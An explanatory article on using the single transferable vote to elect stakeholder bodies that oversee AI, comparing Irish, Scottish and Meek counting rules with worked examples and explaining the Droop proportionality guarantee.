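# The single transferable vote as a way to represent groups with a stake in AI, and where its proportionality guarantee fails

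## Choosing representatives for people with different stakes in AI

The single transferable vote (STV) fills several seats from ranked ballots. Voters number the candidates in order of preference, and votes that a candidate cannot use pass to the voter's next choice. According to The Irish Times' *Proportional representation*, Irish voters have elected their parliament by STV since the state was founded, and they also use it to elect local councillors and members of the European Parliament. Malta uses it too, as does Northern Ireland for its Assembly and councils, and Scotland has used it for councils since 2007. STV is attractive because it gives proportional representation, so a group with a third of the votes can expect roughly a third of the seats. Nobody has to register the group as a party, or even know beforehand that it exists.

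STV is a plausible way to fill seats on a body that oversees artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies, professions and members of the public with an interest in how AI systems behave want different things and do not divide neatly into parties.

### Majority and proportional voting

An STV ballot paper lists all the candidates. Voters write 1 beside their first choice, 2 beside their second, and so on, and may stop at any point. A voter's lower preferences matter only once a candidate they ranked higher has been elected or eliminated. A candidate wins by reaching the quota, a number of votes that depends on the number of seats. Each count covers one district, a part of the electorate that fills its own seats. In Irish local elections, the districts are local electoral areas, and each has several seats.

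Many boards and committees use some form of majority voting instead of STV. Suppose a board has five seats, each voter may support five candidates, and the five with the most support win. If 51% of voters back the same five people, those five win every seat, because no other candidate can get more than 49%. Splitting the electorate into five single-seat districts may not change this, because a group with 51% in every district still wins every seat. Under STV, with all five seats in one district and each side ranking its own candidates first, the same voters would elect three members from the larger side and two from the smaller.

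Defenders of majority voting value a board that can act without bargaining and that voters can hold to account as a unit. Majority voting is also unavoidable when filling a single post, which cannot be divided among groups even with ranked ballots, such as those Ireland uses to elect its president. The case for proportional seats is strongest when a body has several members, sits for years and makes many decisions, because a minority shut out by majority voting at the election has no voice in any of those decisions.

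### Who has a stake, and why they disagree

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) defines the stakeholders of an AI system as the people it will affect. This broad group includes the large developers that train the most capable models and sell access to them, open-weight developers that publish a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, and deployers, the firms and public agencies that use models built by others. It also includes auditors who test the systems, civil society organisations that campaign about them, and members of the public, who live with the results, often without having chosen to use the system.

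A single proposed rule can divide these groups. If developers had to withdraw any model that turned out to be dangerous, a large developer that runs its models on its own computers could comply within the hour, but an open-weight developer could not comply at all, because other people would already have copies. A compulsory outside audit before each release would bring auditors more clients. A large developer could afford the audits more easily than a start-up could, and might welcome a rule that burdens its competitors more. Deployers would want the new model on time, but they would also want someone else to be responsible for its mistakes. Civil society groups would probably ask for the findings to be published, which a developer might resist.

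Conflicts also arise over ordinary products. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) imagine a chatbot that helps secondary school students find a university course. The education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents' associations want it to include scholarships and admission requirements, and each university wants its own programmes near the top.

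Members of a group don't necessarily vote as a bloc. A start-up that publishes its weights might side with civil society on disclosure and with the large developers on licensing. Any scheme that sorts stakeholders into fixed categories has to ignore this overlap, but a ranked ballot lets the start-up support candidates from both groups.

Researchers disagree about who counts as a stakeholder in AI. Conitzer and colleagues include small children and non-human animals, who would need someone else to speak for them. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected, including the general public, but their formal model leaves out the company that controls the system, on the ground that it already has the final say over the design. By that reasoning, a developer should perhaps have no vote in electing a body that supervises its own model. Bachmann and colleagues also point out that an AI system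 affects some people far more than others, which may justify giving more weight to the preferences of those most affected. STV usually counts every ballot equally, so whoever draws up the electoral roll largely decides how much weight each group gets.

### The proposal to elect assemblies

The idea of electing people to guide an AI system grew out of the practical problem of deciding whose feedback to use in training. Developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers and then train the model towards the preferred ones, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Conitzer and colleagues, whose paper came out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, note that developers had mostly recruited evaluators through crowdwork and outsourcing services such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. They argue that choosing evaluators in a more principled way would be fairer,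 would be less likely to miss something important, and would win the system wider acceptance.

Conitzer and colleagues offer several ways to choose representatives. These include drawing a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, and letting stakeholders vote under a procedure designed to produce a proportional assembly. Another is liquid democracy, in which people hand their say to someone they trust, who may hand it on again. The paper discusses the election in only one sentence. It names no counting rule and refers readers to a chapter of a 2023 textbook by Martin Lackner and Piotr Skowron, which deals with ballots on which voters approve candidates without ranking them. STV is thus one way to carry out the proposal, but the paper does not single it out.

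Later work has mostly developed other parts of the agenda. In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) worked out how well a sample can represent a population. Qiu treats juries, legislatures and the preference data behind language models as finite collections of opinions, each from one person on one issue. On yes-or-no issues, if the sample is large enough, the support it shows for any permitted outcome will very probably be within a chosen margin of the support in the whole population. The sample has to grow with the variety of permitted outcomes, and roughly fourfold each time the margin halves. Qiu also proves that when issues have three or more options and every combination of rankings is a permitted outcome, no procedure based on such samples can meet probabilistic versions of three standard conditions at once, one of which is respect for preferences that everybody shares.

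These results assume random draws. Candidates for office are not drawn at random, so only the counting rule can ensure that an elected assembly is representative. Relying on the counting rule could be an advantage for small bodies. If a lottery picks four members from a large population, it leaves out a group with a quarter of that population about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). With forty members, the chance is negligible. STV would give that group one of four seats every time, so long as its members ranked the same candidates first.

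Bachmann and colleagues apply multi-winner elections, in which voters choose a fixed number of winners from a longer list, to things other than people. Stakeholders could elect the handful of measures that a system must satisfy before anyone deploys it. They could also elect the values that make up its constitution, the written set of principles that some developers use in training. Stakeholders would then decide directly, without representatives. But they would need a view on technical measures, and Bachmann and colleagues accept that the public might need intermediaries, such as advocacy organisations or regulators, to take part on its behalf. They propose no institution and leave open who exactly the stakeholders are. An elected council is the more familiar way to deal with voters' lack of expertise, since they need only judge whom to trust.

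### How AI bodies choose their members now

Existing bodies choose their members differently. The 40 members of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence assess research on AI's opportunities and risks. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly then appoints. Expertise is the main criterion, but the selection also considers geographical and gender balance, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026).

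The Assembly approved the whole list in a single vote on 12 February 2026, by 117 to 2 with 2 abstentions. According to the United Nations' record of the meeting, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about one expert, whom Russia had nominated. Because it could not vote on that expert separately, it abstained on all 40. Choosing the members did not end the argument about influence either. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that those countries wanted governments to have more say over nominations and that richer countries resisted. Both sides wanted to keep the panel independent of the technology industry, but four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology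 companies.

The members of the UN panel serve as individual experts, so it may be unfair to judge them as representatives. The European Union's Advisory Forum is a better comparison because it exists to bring stakeholders' views to the officials who apply the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission appoints the forum's members, and in June 2026 it named 174 from more than 700 applicants. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, between smaller and larger firms.

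*Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), by ECNL, a non-profit legal centre with a member on the forum, objects that only 36 of the forum's 174 members, about a fifth, represent registered non-profit organisations. The Act does not specify what share would be balanced. An election would determine each group's share, but the dispute would then be about who could vote. If the 700 applicants had elected the forum from among themselves, its make-up would have depended on who had applied.

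The forum does hold one election of its own, for its two co-chairs. On 16 November 2026 its members chose one to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Reserving a post for each camp protects the smaller one, but it also fixes the camps in advance, so the open-weight start-up with mixed loyalties has to count as commercial.

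Membership fees determine representation more openly at the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025 to look after shared standards for AI agents, such as the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to tools and data. A platinum membership costs $350,000 a year and carries a guaranteed seat on the governing board, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page. There are eight such memberships. TelecomTV's *Linux Foundation announces the formation of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)* lists the founding holders as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The board then gave each of the eight a place on the foundation's technical committee, which reviews new projects. By October 2026 the foundation had 305 member organisations. Associate members have no vote and no representative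 on the board. One argument for this arrangement is that the companies that pay for a standard and build on it have good reason to make it work. But deployers too small to pay depend on their interests coinciding with those of the eight.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported that they would model it on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027 and without government oversight. If its board has seats for anyone besides the founders, someone will have to decide who fills them.

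Some technical organisations already use STV. Members of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, use it to elect people to its Advisory Board and Technical Architecture Group. The Apache Software Foundation's members elect its board of directors by STV, and in 2021 the volunteers behind Wikipedia and its sister projects used it to fill four seats on the Wikimedia Foundation's board. These organisations have members who know the work and a settled list of who may vote. The UN panel and the EU forum, by contrast, appoint their members, and the Agentic AI Foundation's guaranteed seats go to those who pay for them. STV is a proposed model for bodies like these, and the obvious test case is Ireland, which has used it in public elections for a century.

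How far the experience of Irish councils applies to an AI oversight body depends on several questions. How large must a group be before STV guarantees it a seat, and how must its members vote? Does the guarantee hold when districts are small, when like-minded people rank different candidates, or when parties tell their supporters how to vote? An Irish electoral register lists people, who each get one ballot, but a company can set up subsidiaries and an AI system can be copied. Would the guarantee still mean anything if either could add voters to the register, or if AI systems filled in the ballots? And if a minority wins seats, how much say does it get over what the AI system does?

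## How the votes are counted

Officials begin an STV count by sorting the ballots by first preference and working out the quota. Then, until all the seats are full, they transfer any elected candidate's surplus, meaning votes above the quota, to the next preferences on the ballots. If nobody has a surplus, they eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and transfer those votes in the same way. A ballot may help several candidates, but it never counts for more than one vote in total.

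### The quota

The quota is the smallest whole number of votes that prevents the count from producing more winners than there are seats. With 100 ballots and four seats, the quota is 21. A quota of 20 would be too low, because five candidates could have 20 votes each. Five candidates cannot all have 21, since that would take 105 votes, but four can, with 16 votes left over.

The same reasoning works for any number of ballots and seats. With V valid ballots and S seats, S + 1 candidates can each hold q votes only if (S + 1) × q is at most V. The smallest whole-number value of q that makes this impossible is V ÷ (S + 1), rounded down, plus one. This is the Droop quota, which Irish and Scottish election law both use. The Department of Housing, Planning & Local Government's *A Guide to Ireland’s PR-STV Voting System* gives the example of 1,000 ballots and four seats. The quota is 201, and four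 winners with 201 votes each leave only 196 for anyone else.

A higher quota, such as 25 (100 ballots divided by four seats), would also prevent a fifth winner. But candidates already sure of a seat would then keep more votes than they needed, and fewer votes would pass to other candidates.

### An example council

Suppose 100 people with a stake in AI elect a council of four. L1 and L2 are the large developers' candidates, O1 is the open-weight developers' candidate, C1 and C2 come from civil society, and A1 is an auditor. The voters fill in their ballots as follows.

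| Voters | Group | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Large developers | L1, L2, A1, C1, C2, O1 |
| 15 | Large developers | L2, L1, A1, C1, C2, O1 |
| 22 | Open-weight developers | O1, A1, C1 |
| 13 | Civil society | C1, C2, A1 |
| 11 | Civil society | C2, C1, A1 |
| 9 | Auditors | A1, C1, C2 |

The next table gives each candidate's votes after every step of the count.

| Candidate | First preferences | After L1's surplus | After L2's surplus | After O1's surplus | After C2 drops out |
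|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 30 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| L2 | 15 | 24 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| O1 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| C1 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 24 |
| C2 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | – |
| A1 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 13 |

L1 and O1 win seats on first preferences, L1 with a surplus of nine votes and O1 with a surplus of one. The larger surplus goes first. All of L1's supporters ranked L2 second, so L2 rises to 24 votes and wins a seat with a surplus of three. Since L1 and L2 both have seats, those three votes go to the next candidate on the ballots, A1. O1's surplus vote also goes to A1.

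That leaves one seat and no surplus. C2 has the fewest votes and drops out. All 11 of C2's supporters ranked C1 next, so C1 passes the quota and wins the last seat. The large developers have two seats with 45% of the votes, civil society has one with 24%, and the open-weight developers have one with 22%.

The auditor, A1, lost even though every voter ranked A1 in the top three and 76 of the 100 ranked A1 above C1. A1 would have won a straight vote between the two for the last seat. But the large developers and the open-weight developers had already used 63 of their 67 votes to elect three members, so they had only four left to give A1. Supporters of proportional representation would say this is how it should work, because otherwise the same voters would choose all four members. Someone who wanted a council of broadly acceptable people might still regret losing A1.

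### Moving whole papers in Ireland

L1 has 30 ballot papers and needs 21, so someone has to decide which nine are surplus. The choice makes no difference in the example because all 30 papers are identical. In real elections, supporters of the same candidate disagree about their lower preferences, so the choice can matter, and election officials deal with this in different ways.

Irish officials transfer whole ballot papers. Under the Irish Statute Book's *Local Elections Regulations, 1995*, when a candidate reaches the quota on first preferences, officials sort all of that candidate's papers into piles by next available preference and transfer the same proportion of each pile. If 20 of L1's supporters had put L2 second and the other 10 had put A1 second, six papers would go to L2 and three to A1.

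When a batch of transferred papers takes a candidate over the quota, officials draw the surplus only from that batch, called the last parcel. L2's surplus of three therefore comes from the nine papers that arrived from L1, and the 15 papers with L2 as first choice stay with L2. The same rule applies to elections to the Dáil, the lower house of the Irish parliament, under the Electoral Act 1992. The Act's counting rules appear in the Houses of the Oireachtas' *34th Dáil General Election* (2025).

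The 2024 results in that volume show how much the last parcel can matter. The Carlow-Kilkenny constituency had 69,761 valid ballots, five seats and a quota of 11,627. John McGuinness of the Fianna Fáil party began with 9,794 first preferences and passed the quota on the eleventh count, when he received 536 papers from Michael Doyle, a defeated candidate of the Fine Gael party. This gave McGuinness a surplus of 422, and officials took all of it from those 536 papers. The voters who had ranked McGuinness first had no influence over where the surplus went, and 183 of the 422 votes went to Fine Gael candidates.

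Officials did not transfer this surplus immediately. Irish rules let them delay transferring a surplus that is too small to elect anyone or to change which candidate is eliminated next. The lowest candidate in Carlow-Kilkenny was 499 votes behind the next one up, so the 422 surplus votes could not have closed the gap, and officials eliminated that candidate first.

The last seats often go to candidates who have not reached the quota. In Carlow-Kilkenny, three candidates were still competing for two seats after the sixteenth count, and 5,984 votes had dropped out because the ballot papers listed no remaining candidate. Jennifer Murnane O'Connor had 11,446 votes, Natasha Newsome Drennan 8,791 and Áine Gladney Knox 8,659. No remaining surplus could help Gladney Knox catch up, so the other two won, even though Newsome Drennan was 2,836 votes short of the quota. Under the local regulations, as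 made in 1995, a count also ends early when the number of remaining candidates equals the number of remaining seats, or when only one seat is left and one candidate has more votes than all the others combined plus any surplus not yet transferred.

### Moving fractions of votes in Scotland

In Scottish council elections, officials transfer all of a candidate's papers at a reduced value, so they don't have to choose which ones to move. *The Scottish Local Government Elections Order 2011* sets each paper's new value as the candidate's surplus multiplied by the paper's current value and divided by the candidate's total votes. Officials calculate this to five decimal places and ignore any further digits. L1 has 30 votes and a surplus of nine, so all 30 papers go to L2, each worth 0.3 of a vote.

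Every paper L2 holds then carries part of its surplus of three votes. The 15 first-preference papers, at 0.125 each, and the 30 papers from L1, at 0.0375 each, give A1 three votes. O1's 22 papers are worth 0.04545 each, or 0.9999 in total, so A1 ends with 12.9999 votes instead of 13. C1 still wins the last seat.

The results can differ if L2's supporters disagree with L1's. Suppose the 15 people who put L2 first had ranked C2 third instead of A1. An Irish count would ignore those third choices and still give A1 all three surplus votes. A Scottish count would give 1.875 votes to C2 and 1.125 to A1, leaving A1 with the fewest votes, so A1 would drop out before C2. C1 would win either way, but in a closer contest the order of elimination could decide a seat.

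The Irish and Scottish rules also differ in how they treat ballots that rank only one candidate. If 12 of L1's 30 supporters had ranked nobody else, Irish officials would take all nine surplus votes from the other 18 papers, and L2 would still reach 24. In Scotland those 18 papers would be worth 0.3 each, so L2 would gain only 5.4 votes and stop at 20.4, just below the quota. The other 3.6 votes would drop out of the count. The Irish method wastes fewer votes, but it makes the influence of one supporter's second choice depend on how many other supporters made one.

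### The Meek count

The Meek count, which needs a computer, differs from the Scottish count mainly in that elected candidates go on receiving votes and the quota falls as ballots run out of choices (Lieberman and Jones, 2026, *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections*). Each elected candidate has a keep weight, the share of every incoming vote that the candidate retains. The computer adjusts these weights until every elected candidate holds exactly the quota. At the same time, it recalculates the quota by subtracting the votes with no choices left from the number of ballots, then dividing by the number of seats plus one.

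The Meek quota is not rounded, so the example council starts with a quota of exactly 20. Five candidates could reach it only by tying on 20 votes each. Once L1, L2 and O1 have seats, L1 keeps about 0.59 of each vote or part of a vote it receives, L2 about 0.73 and O1 about 0.91. If a ballot ranks L1, L2 and A1 in that order, L1 keeps 0.59 of the vote and passes 0.41 to L2. L2 keeps 0.30 of the vote and passes the remaining 0.11 to A1. A ballot that ranks L2 first and L1 second also passes on 0.11, because L1 can still receive votes from L2 after winning a seat.

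With the lower quota, the large developers pass a total of five votes to A1 and the open-weight developers pass two, so A1 has 16 votes instead of 13. C2 still has the fewest, and C1 still beats A1 to the last seat with 24.

The falling quota matters more when voters rank few candidates. If 12 of L1's supporters had ranked only L1, the quota would drop to about 19.1. L1 would need fewer votes and could pass on more, so L2 would reach about 21.5 votes and win a seat immediately. In the Scottish count, L2 would have 20.4 votes at that point and would not yet be elected.

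### Chance in Irish counts

Moving whole papers brings chance into the Irish count. Officials mix all the papers before they start, and when only part of a pile has to move, they take the papers from the top. The order of the pile doesn't affect how many votes each candidate receives in that transfer, but it can affect later transfers, because papers with the same next preference may have different preferences further down.

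Cochran's *Analysis of the Ballot Shuffling Attack on Irish ballot counting* shows the effect with five ballots and three seats, where the quota is two. Two voters rank A, B, C; two rank A, B, D; and one ranks B, C, D. A wins with four votes, and A's two spare papers go to B. B now has three votes, one more than the quota, and the spare vote must come from the two papers just transferred. If both rank C next, C wins the last seat, and if both rank D next, D wins it. If one ranks C next and the other D, officials draw lots.

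After a thorough shuffle, C and D would each win half the time, even though three of the five voters prefer C to D. The ballot with B as first choice would go to C, but the last-parcel rule excludes it from the transfer. A Scottish count would use every ballot and elect C with about 0.67 of a vote to D's 0.33.

A recount cannot remove the effect of chance in the shuffle, because the regulations forbid officials from changing the order of the papers in any parcel. Cochran suggests letting a losing candidate ask for a reshuffle. Cochran also points out that a dishonest counter could help a favoured candidate by moving papers with a useful third preference nearer the top. An electronic voting machine could do the same by reordering the ballots.

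With thousands of ballots, chance usually matters much less. In Carlow-Kilkenny, Catherine Callaghan's surplus took Peter Cleere over the quota, so his surplus had to come from the 1,772 papers he received from her. Gladney Knox gained 38 votes from Cleere's surplus and Newsome Drennan gained 22. A different shuffle might have changed those figures slightly, but it would probably not have overturned Newsome Drennan's 132-vote lead for the last seat.

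Wichmann's *Changing the Irish STV Rules* gives some idea of how often chance could decide a seat. Complete ballot records were available for only three constituencies, which had voted electronically in 2002, so Wichmann generated ballots to match the published results of the 1992 and 1997 Dáil elections. He simulated three counts for each constituency at each election, 246 in all. The Irish rules and the Meek count chose different winners in 17 of these counts, affecting 18 of 993 seats, or 1.8%. Wichmann then reordered the ballots in those 17 counts to favour the Meek result, which changed the winner under the Irish rules in eight of them.

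Those eight cases are about 3% of the simulated counts, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of how often chance decides real Irish elections. Wichmann arranged the papers deliberately, and a random shuffle would change the result less often. But Wichmann looked for the effect only where the two counts disagreed, and may have missed cases elsewhere. The simulated ballots also differed from real ones in some patterns, such as how often voters paired particular candidates.

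Studies of the real ballots from 2002 disagree about whether the order of the ballot papers can change who is elected. Wichmann found that it did not affect the results in the three constituencies. Weeks (2011), in *Tolerable chance or undesirable arbitrariness?*, ran simulations on 150,000 ballots from 2002, studied transfers at Irish elections since 1980, and concluded that the method was arbitrary enough to elect different members of parliament.

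Ireland could remove most of this uncertainty by changing its rules. Tasmania, Northern Ireland and the Irish Senate had already made the role of chance insignificant, according to *Chance in preferential voting systems* (Coakley and O Neill, 1984). Coakley and O Neill's main reservation was the extra work for people counting by hand, which they thought computers could do. A new body that collected its ballots electronically would have little reason to copy the Irish method.

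### How often the choice of count matters

The Scottish and Meek counts both avoid chance, but they do not always elect the same people. Bardal, Brill and colleagues (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Practice*, ran both counts on the ballots from 1,070 Scottish council elections and found different winners in 108, or 10.1%. Wichmann found a difference between the Irish and Meek counts in about 7% of simulated elections, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different electorates.

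In one of the 108 Scottish elections, seven candidates competed for three seats in Midlothian's ward 2 in 2012. Labour's Derek Milligan and the Scottish National Party's B. Constable won seats under both counts. The third seat went to I. Baxter of the Greens under the Scottish count and to Labour's L. Milliken under the Meek count, so Labour won either one seat or two depending on how the same ballots were counted.

 

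The changing quota probably explains the difference. Milligan had 1,574 first preferences against a quota of 1,284, and 1,218 of those voters put Milliken second. The Scottish transfer of Milligan's surplus would have given Milliken about 224 votes, for a total of about 749. Baxter began with 671 and must have overtaken Milliken later, as other candidates were eliminated. In a Meek count, the quota would have fallen each time other ballots ran out of choices. Milligan would then have needed fewer votes, and most of the votes released would have gone to Milliken.

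Wichmann prefers the Meek count, partly because candidates with no chance of winning cannot affect its result. In 13 of the 17 simulated elections where the Irish and Meek winners differed, removing the hopeless candidates and repeating the Irish count produced the Meek winners. This could matter for an AI oversight body if extra candidates were easy to nominate. Wichmann also found the Meek count simpler to program. It took less than half as many lines of code as one version of the Irish rules, which needed roughly 2,000.

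People cannot realistically check a Meek count by hand, because the computer recalculates every keep weight at each stage. Candidates' agents can watch Irish officials move each paper, and Scottish officials may count a by-election manually. Voters who distrust the organisation running the computer might reasonably prefer a count they can follow. They would still have STV's proportionality guarantee, which Bardal and colleagues confirm that both the Scottish and Meek counts satisfy. In Midlothian, either winner of the third seat was compatible with the guarantee.

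## Solid coalitions and what the count guarantees

The 24 civil society voters in the example council split between C1 and C2, but they still won a seat because they all ranked both candidates above everyone else. Voters who do this form a solid coalition, and the case for calling STV proportional rests on what it guarantees them.

### What makes a coalition solid

Voters form a solid coalition for a set of candidates if each ranks every candidate in the set above every candidate outside it. They may disagree about the order of the candidates within the set and of those outside it. They don't have to belong to the same organisation, or even know about each other. A ballot that stops before listing the whole set does not count towards the coalition for that set.

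One voter can belong to several solid coalitions. The nine auditors and the 24 civil society voters all put A1, C1 and C2 in their top three places, so these 33 people are a solid coalition for those three candidates. The 24 civil society voters are also a solid coalition for C1 and C2 alone.

*The Expanding Approvals Rule* (Aziz and Lee, 2017) traces the guarantee to the philosopher Michael Dummett, author of *Voting Procedures* (1984). Dummett thought a minority should not have to coordinate its ballots to get its share of the seats. If enough voters rank the same few candidates above all others, in whatever order, some of those candidates should win. In *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, the mathematician Woodall (1994) called a precise version of this requirement the most important property of STV and "a sine qua non for a fair election rule".

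### The Droop and Hare versions

*Thresholds quantifying proportionality criteria for election methods* (Janson, 2018) gives Woodall's wording in full. In an election with V ballots and S seats, if a solid coalition for m candidates has more than k × V ÷ (S + 1) voters, where k is a whole number no larger than m, then at least k of those candidates must win. If the coalition has enough voters for more seats than it has candidates, all its candidates should be elected.

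This is the Droop version of the guarantee, because V ÷ (S + 1) is the Droop quota before rounding. On the example council, a coalition needs more than 20 of the 100 ballots to be guaranteed a seat, so at least 21. The Hare version, named after Thomas Hare, the Victorian inventor of STV, requires at least k × V ÷ S voters, or 25 for one seat. The next table shows the minimum number of seats each version guarantees each group.

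| Solid coalition | Candidates | Voters | Droop version | Hare version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers | L1, L2 | 45 | 2 | 1 |
| Open-weight developers | O1 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Civil society | C1, C2 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| Civil society and auditors | A1, C1, C2 | 33 | 1 | 1 |

A council of L1, L2, A1 and C1 would satisfy the Hare version, even though it would leave the 22 open-weight voters unrepresented. The Droop version rules that council out. It entitles the first three groups to two, one and one seats, which fills all four, so L1, L2 and O1 must win along with either C1 or C2. Either one would also meet the claim of the 33 voters in the last row.

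Aziz, Lederer and colleagues give a smaller example in *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences*, with eight voters and two seats. Three voters put candidate a first and three put e first. The Droop version requires a and e to win. The Hare version applies only to groups of at least four, and the only such group ranks a, b and c above the other candidates, in varying orders. It would therefore allow b and d to win, although nobody put b first.

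In a single-seat election, the Hare version guarantees almost nothing, because a group would need every vote to have a claim to the seat. Casey and Elkind (2025), in *Justified Representation*, make this point about ballots on which voters approve candidates without ranking them, and it also holds for rankings. The Droop version guarantees that if more than half the voters rank the same set of candidates above all others, one of those candidates wins the seat. Woodall calls this property majority.

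No voting rule can guarantee seats to smaller groups than the Droop version does. If five groups of 20 voters compete for four seats and each group supports only its own candidate, one group will get no seat, so no rule can guarantee a seat to every group of 20. Dummett was a stern critic of STV and proposed a rival system, but according to Aziz and Lee he accepted that no system could guarantee more to minorities.

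The guarantee can exclude a candidate who would beat every other candidate in a straight vote. In the example, this happens to the auditor, A1, who would beat L1 or L2 by 55 to 45 and the other three candidates by more. No rule that satisfies the Droop version could have elected A1, because that version reserves all four seats for other candidates. Woodall constructed a starker case with two seats, in which 36% of voters rank a first, 34% rank b first, 30% rank c first, and everyone ranks d second. Candidates a and b must win, although d would beat either of them comfortably. Woodall concluded that a rule for filling several seats should not have to elect a candidate like d.

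### Why STV satisfies the guarantee

Once C2 had dropped out, C1 held all 24 civil society votes, more than a quota, so it was safe from elimination. The same thing happens with any large enough coalition.

For the general case, let q be the whole-number quota, and take a solid coalition with at least k × q ballots and at least k candidates. The coalition's ballots stay with its own candidates while any of them are still in the running, because a ballot moves only to the next available preference and every member ranked all of the coalition's candidates above everyone else.

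Each winner keeps at most one quota of votes, and officials transfer the rest. If j of the coalition's candidates have won, they hold at most j × q of its votes. After any surplus transfers, its remaining candidates hold the others, at least (k − j) × q votes.

Now suppose eliminations have left the coalition with exactly k candidates, counting the j who have already won. The k − j remaining candidates share at least (k − j) × q votes, an average of at least one quota each, so at least one of them has a quota and wins. After that winner's surplus is transferred, the candidates who remain again average at least a quota each, so another wins, and this repeats until all k have seats.

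Other candidates cannot fill the seats first. If S candidates had each won with a quota while the coalition was still short of a seat, the winners would hold S × q votes and the coalition's remaining candidates would hold at least q more. The total would be at least (S + 1) × q votes, and the quota is set so that this is always more than the number of ballots. Candidates can also win without a quota when there are as many seats left as candidates, but then the coalition's remaining candidates win too.

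Aziz and Lee prove the result for counts that transfer fractions of votes, as in Scotland. They use essentially the same argument, following the coalition until eliminations leave it with only as many candidates as the seats it is guaranteed.

### Whole papers and whole-number quotas

The proof also works for the Irish count, with one qualification about rounding. The coalition's total does not depend on which papers officials transfer, because any of its own papers that they transfer will go to another of its candidates. The last-parcel rule and the shuffling of the papers can therefore change which of a coalition's candidates win, but they cannot take away a guaranteed seat.

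The proof assumes that officials transfer any surplus before they eliminate a candidate, but Irish officials may postpone transferring a small one. Under an amendment in the Irish Statute Book, however, they cannot do this if all the untransferred surpluses together would bring the highest remaining candidate to the quota.

That exception is too narrow to break the guarantee. Suppose the quota is 21 and a coalition has exactly 42 votes and two candidates. If one candidate has 24 votes, the other has 18, and officials must transfer the three surplus votes because they are enough to elect the second candidate. The same holds for larger coalitions. When a coalition has only as many candidates left as it has full quotas of votes, any votes its unelected candidates still need are in an untransferred surplus, so that surplus is large enough to elect one of them.

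The Irish rule that ends a count early, when one candidate is far enough ahead for the last seat, does not break the guarantee either. If a coalition were still due that seat, its remaining candidates' votes plus any untransferred surplus would total at least a quota. A candidate outside the coalition could beat that total only with more than a quota, and there are not enough ballots for both.

Aziz and Lee seem to contradict this by proving that STV with whole-vote transfers fails the guarantee. Their example has ten voters and seven seats. Six voters rank the same four candidates at the top in the same order, and the other four voters each put a different candidate first. The whole-number quota is two, so electing three of the six voters' shared candidates uses up all six votes. Their fourth candidate has no votes left and is eliminated, and the other four voters' favourites take the last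 four seats with one vote each.

Aziz and Lee measure the guarantee by the exact quota, 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25, which entitles the six voters to four seats. Officials who transfer whole ballot papers cannot use a quota of 1.25, so they round it up to two. Six votes make exactly three quotas of two, so the six voters got three seats. Rounding causes this shortfall, which is large here only because the electorate is tiny. It adds at most one vote to the quota, so a coalition needs at most one extra ballot for each seat. In Carlow-Kilkenny in 2024, rounding did not change how many ballots a coalition needed for any number of seats.

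Because the quota is rounded, a group in a close contest can still lose a seat by gaining a supporter. *Another Note on the Droop Quota and Rounding* (Janson 2011) describes an election for five seats in which 500 voters support the same five candidates and 99 support a sixth. The quota is 100, and the larger group wins every seat. If one more voter joins that group, the quota rises to 101. Electing four of its candidates then uses 404 of its 501 votes, leaving 97 for the fifth, who loses to the candidate with 99.

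Janson recommends using the exact quota wherever possible, and sees no compelling reason to use a whole number except in counts that transfer whole votes. An AI oversight body that counted by computer could follow that advice. For Irish councils the problem is too small to matter much. The editor of *Voting matters*, a journal on voting systems, likewise wrote in Issue 24 (2007) that some counting methods fail the Droop test "at least in marginal situations".

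### What other voters cannot change

Most importantly, the proof shows that a solid coalition gets its seats however everyone else votes. The quota depends only on the number of ballots and seats, and no step in the proof uses the rankings of voters outside the coalition.

Suppose the other 76 voters in the example all rank the civil society candidates, C1 and C2, last and plan their ballots together. To keep both candidates off the council, they would have to elect four of their own, which takes 84 votes, eight more than they have. Under majority voting, the same 76 people could fill every seat.

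Smaller groups have no such guarantee. The nine auditors might have won a seat if more voters in other groups had ranked A1 higher, or if those groups had been more divided, but they could not have counted on either. A group with 21 committed voters on a roll of 100 can be sure of a seat before the election, however many others turn out, because lower turnout can only reduce the quota.

Outsiders can, however, influence which of the coalition's candidates wins. If all nine auditors had put C2 first, C2 would have taken the civil society seat, although more civil society voters preferred C1. A hostile majority could likewise use its spare votes to pick the more accommodating of two opponents. A coalition can prevent this by nominating only as many candidates as it expects to elect, but its voters then have less choice.

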